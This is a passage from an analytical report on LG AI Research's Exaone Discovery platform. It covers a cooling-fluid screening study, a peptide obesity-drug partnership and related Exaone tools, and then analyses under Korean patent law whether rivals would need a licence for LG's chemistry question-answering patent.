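*High-Accuracy Physical Property Prediction for Organics via Molecular Representation Learning* (2025), a paper on a different property model called Org-Mol, gives typical targets:

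| Property | Target | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dielectric constant, a measure of how strongly the liquid responds to an electric field | Below 3.20 at room temperature | A high value can disturb fast signals in the submerged circuits |
| Kinematic viscosity, or resistance to flow | Below 12 centistokes at 40°C | A thin liquid moves easily past hot components |
| Thermal conductivity | Above 0.140 watts per metre per degree | Heat passes more readily into the liquid |

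The Org-Mol researchers also wanted a liquid that does little harm to the environment, so they concentrated on synthetic esters, which break down well in nature. Chemists can make an ester by combining an alcohol with an acid. But the ester group is polar, meaning its electric charge is unevenly spread, and this raises the dielectric constant. Longer carbon chains reduce the effect but tend to make the liquid thicker. Choosing an ester therefore requires a compromise between two of the targets.

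#### LG's screening study

LG's most detailed public evidence on cooling fluids is the 2025 paper by Kim, Jeong and colleagues on GATE, the model that predicts 34 properties together. They used requirements from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs and standards for data-centre equipment. The search narrowed the candidates in stages:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine ingredients on a computer | About 2.54 billion possible products, of which 2.06 billion came from alcohols and acids |
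| Predict properties and remove unsuitable molecules | 92,861 promising molecules |
| Compare predictions with measurements or published values | Four of the molecules |
| Test whether the proposed synthesis works | One product made, with 87% of the maximum possible yield |

About one product in 27,000 passed the screen. The four molecules the researchers checked performed about as well as a commercial coolant or better. This is much stronger evidence than LG has given for Ramsidil, because other chemists can look up the substances and repeat the measurements.

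However, four molecules are too few to tell how many of the other 92,857 are suitable. Even if the researchers had picked the four at random and all had met every requirement, the share of suitable molecules could be as low as about 47%, at 95% confidence. Researchers also seldom pick at random, and tend to test molecules that they can buy or make easily, or that already have published measurements.

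The Org-Mol researchers had reached a similar point by January 2025, nine months before LG's paper. They screened millions of candidates and measured the dielectric constant, thermal conductivity, and viscosity at 40°C and 100°C of two of them in the laboratory. LG searched a far larger list and predicted more properties, but it isn't the only group that can find plausible cooling fluids with a property model and test a few in the laboratory.

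#### How far the GS Caltex fluid has got

In its July account, LG AI Research doesn't say whether the GS Caltex fluid is one of the molecules in the GATE paper, or give the fluid's composition or any measurements. The paper's results show what LG's method can do, but they may not describe the liquid that LG displayed in Seoul.

Reports also differ on how far the work has progressed. LG AI Research wrote in July that the two companies had "jointly developed" the fluid, which could suggest the work was complete. The Asia Business Daily reported the same week that they were still developing it, and in September 황 also described the work as ongoing. Most likely, the companies have a sample that meets some of their targets, but not yet a finished commercial fluid.

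Before data-centre operators buy such a fluid, GS Caltex would need to show that it doesn't damage cables, seals or circuit boards over years of use. It would also need to make the liquid in large quantities at an acceptable price. GATE's screen included price and supply, but it can't replace a long test with real servers.

### Batteries and semiconductors

LG says it uses Exaone Discovery for battery and semiconductor materials, among other fields, but the public record contains no named substance, number of candidates or laboratory result for either. The battery additive in LG's 2023 demonstration was an example of how the platform would work, and LG's earlier research on battery electrolytes was a separate project.

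LG AI Research also says it has solved more than 100 industrial problems since 2020, including predicting the life and capacity of batteries. Predicting how an existing battery will perform is a different task from finding a new chemical to put in it.

LG Energy Solution, the group's battery maker, also uses the Exaone Forecast model to predict product demand and raw-material prices, according to *LG '엑사원', 산업 데이터 예측 세계 1위⋯구글·알리바바 제쳐* (황, 2026). These predictions might help the company time its lithium purchases better, but they won't help it design electrolytes.

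In a separate result on inorganic materials, LG AI Research said in July that its technology for generating new materials ranked second in the world on LeMat-GenBench, a test of AI models that propose crystal structures. It scores whether the crystals are physically stable, different from known materials and varied. This could matter for batteries and semiconductors, because many of their components are crystals. But a crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, and the methods LG has described for Exaone Discovery deal mainly with individual molecules. The benchmark also scores proposals on a computer, so a high rank doesn't mean that anyone has made the materials.

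### The oral obesity drug

In June 2026, LG AI Research agreed to develop peptide drugs with D&D Pharmatech, a South Korean company that specialises in drugs based on the appetite-reducing hormone GLP-1. The first goal is an obesity tablet that reduces fat while limiting muscle loss, according to Kim (2026) in the Edaily article *LG ExaOne Advances New Drug Development Model*.

Peptides are hard to turn into tablets because digestive enzymes break them down, so most peptide drugs are injected. The two companies are particularly interested in macrocyclic peptides, in which the chain closes into a large ring. A ring can be harder for enzymes to cut, but it is also harder to design. There are 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of ten has about ten trillion possible sequences (20¹⁰), not counting the different ways to close the ring.

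The partners have divided the work. LG AI Research analyses the structure of the molecule in the body that the drug should act on, then designs peptide sequences and candidate structures. D&D Pharmatech handles everything from that point:

- synthesis and laboratory evaluation
- changes to improve the structure
- development of the tablet
- preclinical studies and clinical trials
- applications to regulators around the world

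Kim reported in August that design work had begun. The report gives no number of candidates, sequence or laboratory result, so the project was at a very early stage. Most drug candidates fail, and those that succeed often take a decade or more to get from first design to approval, so even a successful peptide from this project would be unlikely to reach patients for many years.

#### Which Exaone tool LG is using

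Kim calls LG's tool "EXAONE Agent AI". 황 lists the drug project with the platform's other cases but does not say which software designs the peptides. LG uses its product names loosely, so it may count the project as part of Exaone Discovery.

Even so, the project probably needs different models from the ones LG has published for small molecules. A peptide of ten amino acids has roughly 80 non-hydrogen atoms, and LG's denoising distillation method already helped much less with molecules less than half that size. The obesity drug's success or failure would therefore be weak evidence of how well LG's published property models work.

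In February 2025, LG announced a joint project with Baek Minkyung, a biologist at Seoul National University who helped develop the protein-structure program RoseTTAFold. They want to predict how a protein's shape changes with conditions in the body. Better predictions could help LG choose peptide sequences, because a peptide has to fit the shape of its target. LG announced the project more than a year before the D&D Pharmatech agreement, and there is no reported link between the two.

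#### The pathology model and the cancer agent

Exaone Path 2.0, a different product with a similar name, examines images of tissue and predicts whether a tumour has certain genetic mutations. In January 2026, the diagnostics company NGeneBio obtained an exclusive licence to the part that predicts mutations in the gene EGFR, which help doctors choose a treatment for a common type of lung cancer. Kim reports that NGeneBio has begun a clinical trial of software based on that part. Patients predicted to be likely to have a mutation would have a genetic test to confirm it.

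LG AI Research is also developing an AI agent for cancer with Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. It combines tissue images with genetic information and data on how patients respond to drugs, then suggests a treatment strategy. The aim is to shorten an analysis from more than four weeks on average to about a day, according to 장 (2026), in *임우형 LG AI연구원장 "AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼"*.

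Both tools help doctors choose among existing treatments, and neither designs new drugs. Their results shouldn't count as evidence for Exaone Discovery, even when news reports call them all "Exaone".

### The planned autonomous laboratory

LG's planned autonomous laboratory includes Exaone Discovery. 장 reports that the platform will search for and design materials for robots to test, and that LG wants the laboratory to run 24 hours a day.

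김 reported that the laboratory would start operating at the end of 2026, but 황 described autonomous experiments as a long-term plan. Both could be right if LG begins with a few routine experiments and adds harder ones later. Neither said which materials the laboratory will work on first.

The biggest benefit may be new data. For example, GATE had only 387 training values for specific heat. A laboratory that measured ten new liquids a day would double that number in 39 days.

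Automated testing would suit the cooling fluid better than Ramsidil or the obesity drug. A robot can mix a cooling fluid and measure its viscosity within hours, so the results can guide the next experiment. Testing whether Ramsidil reduces hair loss takes months and needs human volunteers. The obesity drug would require years of studies, which D&D Pharmatech would have to run elsewhere.

### Supply to outside companies

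In September 2026, LG AI Research also announced plans to sell its industrial AI models outside LG Group. The main product is Exaone Tabular, which analyses data in rows and columns, such as temperatures and quality measurements from a factory. Lee Hwa-young, who leads the institute's AI business development, said LG would supply it even to its competitor Samsung Electronics if Samsung wanted it. Hwang noted that this didn't mean the companies were in talks.

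LG plans to install the model on customers' own computers in South Korea, so that their data stays in-house, and to offer it through cloud services abroad. It hopes to sell to drug makers, hospitals and energy companies. A drug maker could use Exaone Tabular to predict the quality of a production batch, but this wouldn't help it find a new drug. 김 names one other product in the plan, Data Foundry, which generates training data for AI models.

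LG showed Exaone Discovery at the same event, but neither report lists it among the products for sale. So far, outside organisations have gained access to the technology mainly through joint projects. GS Caltex and D&D Pharmatech develop substances with LG, and the Korea Research Institute of Chemical Technology plans to use the platform under the memorandum it signed in November.

LG's work with the scientific publisher Elsevier is the closest thing to a commercial supply. Elsevier uses LG's chemistry-reading AI to build the data in Reaxys, a service where chemists look up substances, ways to make them, and reactions. The software currently finds individual molecules in images and turns them into searchable data, and the companies plan to extend it to whole reactions, according to 박.

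Elsevier's decision to use LG's reading technology is good evidence that it is useful outside the group, because Elsevier's customers pay for accurate chemical data. But this evidence covers only the first part of the workflow, since Elsevier isn't using LG's software to predict new materials. 박's report gives no error rate or number of documents processed.

### The stage each case has reached

The table gives the latest reported position of each project as of September 2026.

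| Case | Candidates screened | Laboratory evidence made public | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsidil | More than 420,000 | A claim of efficacy, without figures | Preparing for sale |
| GS Caltex cooling fluid | Not reported | A sample on display, without measurements | In development |
| GATE study of cooling fluids | About 2.54 billion | Four molecules checked and one synthesis tested | Published research |
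| Other cosmetic ingredients | More than 40 million | None | No product named |
| Battery and semiconductor materials | Not reported | None | No material named |
| Oral obesity drug | Not reported | None | Early design |

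## Could a competitor build a similar system without a licence?

LG says a competitor would need a licence. According to Financial News, a representative of LG AI Research said it was "essential to sign a patent license agreement" to use a system in which researchers put questions to an AI colleague and check the results. Asia Business Daily reported a broader claim, that any system that lets researchers question an AI co-scientist in ordinary language needs a licence.

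LG's reasoning is partly practical. A chemist reading a patent with 50 drawn molecules may want to ask about several of them in one question. LG says a rival with equally good models would have to make its users type in the structures or link them to the question by hand. If the patent covers every convenient way to avoid that work, the rival must pay for a licence or sell a clumsier product.

This argument has some merit, since a better prediction model doesn't remove any of the claimed steps. But LG's statements are inconsistent. If a rival can avoid the patent by having its users enter structures by hand, some systems that answer chemists' questions in ordinary language don't need a licence. The broader statement, that all such systems need one, can be right only if at least one of the patent's claims doesn't require document reading, and LG's own summary of the claims begins with document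 reading.

### How Korean law defines infringement

Article 94 of South Korea's Patent Act gives a patent's owner the exclusive right to use the invention commercially. Under Article 97, the wording of the claims determines what the patent protects, so a press release can't widen that protection.

Korean courts follow the every-element rule, so a system that skips one claimed step normally doesn't infringe, however similar it looks overall.

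A system's general resemblance to LG's is a poor guide to whether it infringes the patent. *Intelligent System for Automated Molecular Patent Infringement Assessment* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a test of whether language models could tell if particular molecules fell within particular chemical patents. Given a patent's text and drawings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 99% of the protected molecules but wrongly flagged about 68% of the unprotected ones. The researchers' own system, PatentFinder, checked each requirement separately and classified about 84% of each group correctly. Those patents cover substances, while LG's covers a workflow, but a court also has to check every requirement of a workflow patent.

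A competitor can't always escape by making a trivial substitution. Since a ruling in 2000, Korea's Supreme Court has treated a replacement as equivalent to the claimed element if it meets three conditions:

- It solves the problem on the same principle.
- It has substantially the same effect.
- A person skilled in the field could easily have thought of it.

Suppose LG's claim requires a text tag such as "m3", and a rival marks each molecule with a coloured dot so the user can ask about "the blue one". The dot does the same job in the same way, so a court would probably treat it as equivalent. LG would lose this argument if it had deliberately given up such alternatives while the patent office was examining its application.

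Whether a patent covers a similar system depends on the wording of its claims. *Method and Apparatus for Generating Chemical Structure* (권, 강 and colleagues, 2026), a patent from Samsung Electronics and Sungkyunkwan University, describes an encoder that turns a description of a molecule into a latent variable and a decoder that turns the variable into a new description. If Samsung's claims require the encoder and decoder, they don't cover LG's method of pairing ingredients to find cooling fluids, even though both methods propose new molecules.

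### Three possible designs

The outcomes below hold only if LG's broadest claim requires software to extract molecules from a document, assign them identifiers, take a question that uses those identifiers, and answer it with a prediction. The actual claim may require more or fewer steps.

| Design | Extracts from a document | Assigns identifiers | Answers with a prediction | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
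| The user pastes SMILES | No | No | Yes | No infringement |
| The software reads a picture without assigning identifiers | Yes | Depends on what "identifier" means | Yes | Probably no infringement, but open to argument |
| The software performs every claimed step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Infringement, unless a defence applies |

#### Pasting SMILES

Here the chemist types the strings for salicylic acid and acetic anhydride and asks what they form. The software doesn't read any documents. Equivalence is unlikely to help LG, because the chemist does the manual work that LG's system removes.

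The result could change if LG has another independent claim that starts from stored structures. A program that accepted five pasted strings, named them m1 to m5 and answered questions about "m3" might then infringe without opening a document.

#### Reading a picture without identifiers

In this design, the chemist crops a drawing from a paper and asks what would happen if the molecule reacted with water. The software converts the picture to SMILES, runs a reaction model and returns the result.

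The dispute would centre on the word "identifier". Read broadly, it means any data that distinguishes one stored molecule from another, such as a file name or a position in a list. Almost any program that stores several molecules has such data. Read narrowly, it means a visible tag that the user can put in a question, and this program has none.

If a court chose the narrow reading, LG could still argue that clicking or cropping a drawing is equivalent to using a tag, since both let the chemist point to a molecule without describing it. But if LG added the identifiers to its claim during examination to distinguish it from an earlier system, it would have trouble extending the claim to systems without them.

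A competitor might also avoid needing a licence by using a general model that can interpret images. The model could answer directly from a page, without producing a SMILES string or a graph of atoms and bonds. LG would then have to show that the model "extracts" a structure at all.

Some document readers also use the numbers printed beside the drawings. *MoleculeMiner*, by Dey and Stanley, describes a system that looks for a number below or to the right of each molecule, within a distance that depends on the drawing's size. It then finds the same number in the document's tables and attaches the data in that row to the molecule. The user clicks on a molecule to see its yield, purity or other properties.

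MoleculeMiner weakens LG's claim that rivals would have to leave the linking to their users, because it links drawings to data automatically. But it doesn't perform the whole workflow, because it outputs a file that chemists can load into separate prediction software. If one company sold the document reader and another sold the prediction model, neither would carry out every step. Article 127 of the Patent Act also covers supplying something whose only use is to carry out a patented invention, but a document reader that fills in spreadsheets has many other uses.

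#### Performing every step

A company that sold in South Korea a system with all four steps would infringe this hypothetical claim and need a defence, even if its recognition and prediction models were entirely its own.

- **Earlier use.** Article 103 protects a company that had independently developed the invention and was already using it in Korea, or preparing to, when LG applied for the patent.
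- **Public technology.** Korean courts reject infringement claims against a system that was already public when the owner applied, or that a skilled person could easily have derived from public technology.
- **Research.** Article 96 exempts use of an invention for research or experiments. A university studying how well tagged questions work would have a good case. A cosmetics company using the system to find its next ingredient would have a much weaker one.

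The company could also argue that the patent office should never have granted the patent.

### Earlier systems as prior art

Article 29 of the Patent Act requires an invention to be new and inventive. It isn't new if a single earlier disclosure, anywhere in the world, contains every element of the claim. It isn't inventive if a skilled person could easily have arrived at it from what was already public, including by combining several disclosures.

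US law has a similar novelty rule. A US examiner rejected three of the claims for a different question-answering system because a single Chinese patent application already described them, according to an examination record on IPAuthor.

The best-known earlier systems that answer chemists' questions are ChemCrow and Coscientist, both described in papers posted in April 2023. ChemCrow connects the language model GPT-4 to chemistry tools that look up molecules, predict reactions and plan syntheses. Coscientist also uses GPT-4, which searches the web and equipment manuals, designs an experiment and writes code for laboratory machines to run it. Both cover the later parts of LG's workflow, but neither is built around drawings extracted from a document and tagged for use in questions.

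Other programs cover the earlier parts. Dey and Stanley cite ChemSchematicResolver, a 2020 program that reads chemical diagrams together with their labels, and OpenChemIE, a 2024 system that extracts chemical information from whole documents. MoleculeMiner almost certainly came too late to count against LG's patent. It was presented in August 2025, around the time Korea registered the patent, and LG must have applied well before then.

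LG's own publications can also count against it. Kim and Jang (2022), in *[CLEF 2022] Context Aware Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction*, described LG's work with Elsevier on extracting chemical information from text. The post is dated 10 November 2022. The work included picking out the labels that patents give to their examples, but it dealt with written labels, not drawings.

| Disclosure | Public from | Relevant part | Missing from the claimed sequence |
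|---|---|---|---|
| ChemSchematicResolver | 2020 | Links drawings to their labels | Questions and predictions |
| Kim and Jang | November 2022 | Extracts reactions and labels from text | Drawings, questions and predictions |
| ChemCrow | April 2023 | Answers questions with reaction predictions | Extracted and tagged drawings |
| Coscientist | April 2023 | Designs and runs experiments | Extracted and tagged drawings |
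| LG's launch of Exaone Discovery | July 2023 | Extraction, questions, design and synthesis prediction | Any mention of identifiers |

On this evidence, none of the disclosures clearly contains the whole sequence, so an attack on inventiveness looks more promising than one on novelty. ChemCrow's tools needed molecules in text form, many molecules appear only as drawings, and existing programs could turn labelled drawings into text. A challenger would argue that feeding the output of such a program into ChemCrow was an easy and obvious next step.

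LG would reply that nobody had published a system that let a chemist refer to a drawn molecule by its tag and get a prediction about it. It would add that the examiner granted the patent despite the earlier work. That second point depends on which earlier work the examiner considered. Korean patents list the documents the examiner found, so a rival can check whether ChemCrow is among them.

The challenger's argument seems the better one if the claim requires only extraction, tags and a reaction prediction. Each extra detail in the claim, such as a particular way of matching a vague question to the right structure, weakens that argument. If LG applied before April 2023, neither ChemCrow nor Coscientist counts as prior art.

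### Grace periods for LG's own disclosures

LG launched Exaone Discovery publicly on 19 July 2023. Daum's *LG's Exaone 2.0 AI aims to be among the top 1 percent* reported that LG had shown the platform to the press that day, so a challenger could easily prove the date.

A public launch doesn't necessarily prevent inventors from patenting their own invention afterwards. Article 30 of Korea's Patent Act gives inventors 12 months to apply after disclosing an invention themselves, provided they claim this exception and supply evidence of the disclosure. US law also allows up to a year between the disclosure and the earliest application on which the US filing validly relies.

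Europe is much stricter. Articles 54 and 55 of the European Patent Convention excuse an earlier disclosure only if someone made it in evident abuse of the applicant's rights, or if the applicant displayed the invention at an officially recognised international exhibition. An ordinary company launch doesn't qualify. The disclosure must also fall within the six months before the European filing.

| LG's first application | Korea and the United States | Europe |
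|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | The launch doesn't count | The launch doesn't count |
| Within 12 months after the launch | The grace period can excuse the launch | The launch counts |
| After 19 July 2024 | The launch counts | The launch counts |

The related US application probably relies on an earlier one filed by November 2024, possibly in July 2023. LG's launch counts as prior art even in Korea if the Korean patent also dates from November 2024, but it doesn't count anywhere if LG applied just before the launch.

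The grace period for LG's first demonstration, on 8 December 2022, ended a year later. It never covers other people's independent work, so LG couldn't use it in Korea to exclude ChemCrow from the prior art.

Even where the launch counts against the patent, only what it made public matters. LG's release doesn't mention tags. If the demonstration showed a tag such as "m3" on the screen, a recording of it could damage the patent more than the release could.

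### Systems used outside Korea

A chemist in Boston can carry out all the claimed steps on a local server without infringing a Korean patent.

The law is less clear if the server is abroad but the chemist is in Seoul. In a March 2025 case about comments displayed on online videos, Japan's Supreme Court held that a service with servers in the United States could infringe a Japanese patent because it had its effect on users in Japan. Korean courts don't have to follow that ruling, but LG could cite it.

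A company might also use a system abroad to find a molecule and then sell the molecule in Korea. LG's patent probably wouldn't prevent the sale, because the claimed workflow produces information about a substance, not the substance itself. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the US appeals court for patent cases reached that conclusion about drugs identified through a patented screening method.

A competitor could need a licence in the United States if LG's pending application there is granted, but LG can't sue on it before then. If the granted claims are substantially the same as those published on 21 May 2026, LG could then seek a reasonable royalty for use since that date from anyone who had actual notice of the application.

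The US claims could also be broader than the Korean ones. If they followed the abstract on IPQwery, which doesn't mention identifiers, they could cover the picture-reading design that might fall outside the Korean patent.

Broad US claims would also have to overcome *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), in which the same appeals court held that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data isn't enough for a patent. LG would have to show that its invention improves the technology itself, for example by making the link between a drawing and a question more reliable.

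### How a competitor could challenge the Korean patent

For six months after Korea publishes a granted patent, anyone can ask the patent office's trial board to cancel it on the basis of earlier publications. If LG's patent dates from late summer or autumn 2025, that period ended by about spring 2026.

A competitor can still request an invalidation trial under Article 133. Anyone with a legal interest in the outcome can request one, such as a company that sells or plans to sell a similar system. The competitor can argue that the invention wasn't new or inventive, or that LG didn't describe it well enough for others to carry it out. The losing side can appeal to the Patent Court and then to the Supreme Court. If a final decision invalidates the patent, the law generally treats it as never having existed.

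LG can narrow its claims during the trial, but narrower claims would cover fewer competing systems. If LG added experiment design to a claim to avoid an attack based on ChemSchematicResolver and ChemCrow, the claim might survive, but a rival that only answered questions about tagged molecules would no longer infringe it.

A competitor that mainly wants certainty about its own product can instead ask the trial board to rule that the product falls outside the patent's claims. If LG sues first, the court can refuse to enforce a patent that is clearly invalid.

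Rivals have already tried to invalidate LG Chem's patents. SFC, a joint venture between Samsung Display and the Japanese chemical company Hodogaya, challenged an LG Chem patent on OLED materials that contain deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Edaily's *대법 “LG화학 올레드 핵심소재 특허 유효”…SFC 상고 기각* (2026) reported in July that the Supreme Court had dismissed SFC's appeal. In November, the Chinese company Jilin OLED requested an invalidation trial against an LG Chem OLED patent, according to 이's *中지린OLED, LG화학 특허 무효심판 청구* (2026).

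The SFC case suggests what LG might need to defend the Exaone Discovery patent. *Korean Supreme Court upholds LG Chem patent for longer-lasting OLEDs* (Son, 2026), a sponsored article from a law firm, emphasises demonstrated technical effects, amendments to the claims and evidence produced after filing. The effect can be a longer life for an OLED material, and for Exaone Discovery it could be a measured reduction in errors or working time when chemists use tags instead of entering structures themselves. The reported cut from 22 months to one day wouldn't help much, because it concerns screening a long list of substances.

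### Licences and disputes since February 2026

News reports up to November 2026 mention no licence, lawsuit or invalidation request involving patent 10-2869378, and none includes an independent lawyer's assessment of its scope. LG's description of it as a blocking patent therefore remains untested.

The absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence about whether a competitor would need a licence. Rivals may be avoiding the claims, or LG may not have found a system worth suing over. A company also has little reason to pay for an invalidation trial until the patent threatens its business.

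LG's known business deals don't show that anyone has accepted its view of the patent. 박 describes LG's work with Elsevier as a technology partnership and doesn't mention a patent licence. 황 reported that LG offered to supply Samsung with a product, Exaone Tabular. A customer that buys LG's software would normally get permission to use it as part of the sale, which is different from a competitor paying for permission to sell its own system.

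If LG approached a large rival, the two might license patents to each other. 황 reported in November that LG AI Research had filed 1,131 patent applications since 2020, 537 of them in Korea. Samsung has its own chemistry patents, and LG's patent doesn't give LG the right to use technology they cover.

Korea's patent register would show an exclusive licence, because such a licence takes effect only on registration. Companies can agree an ordinary licence privately.
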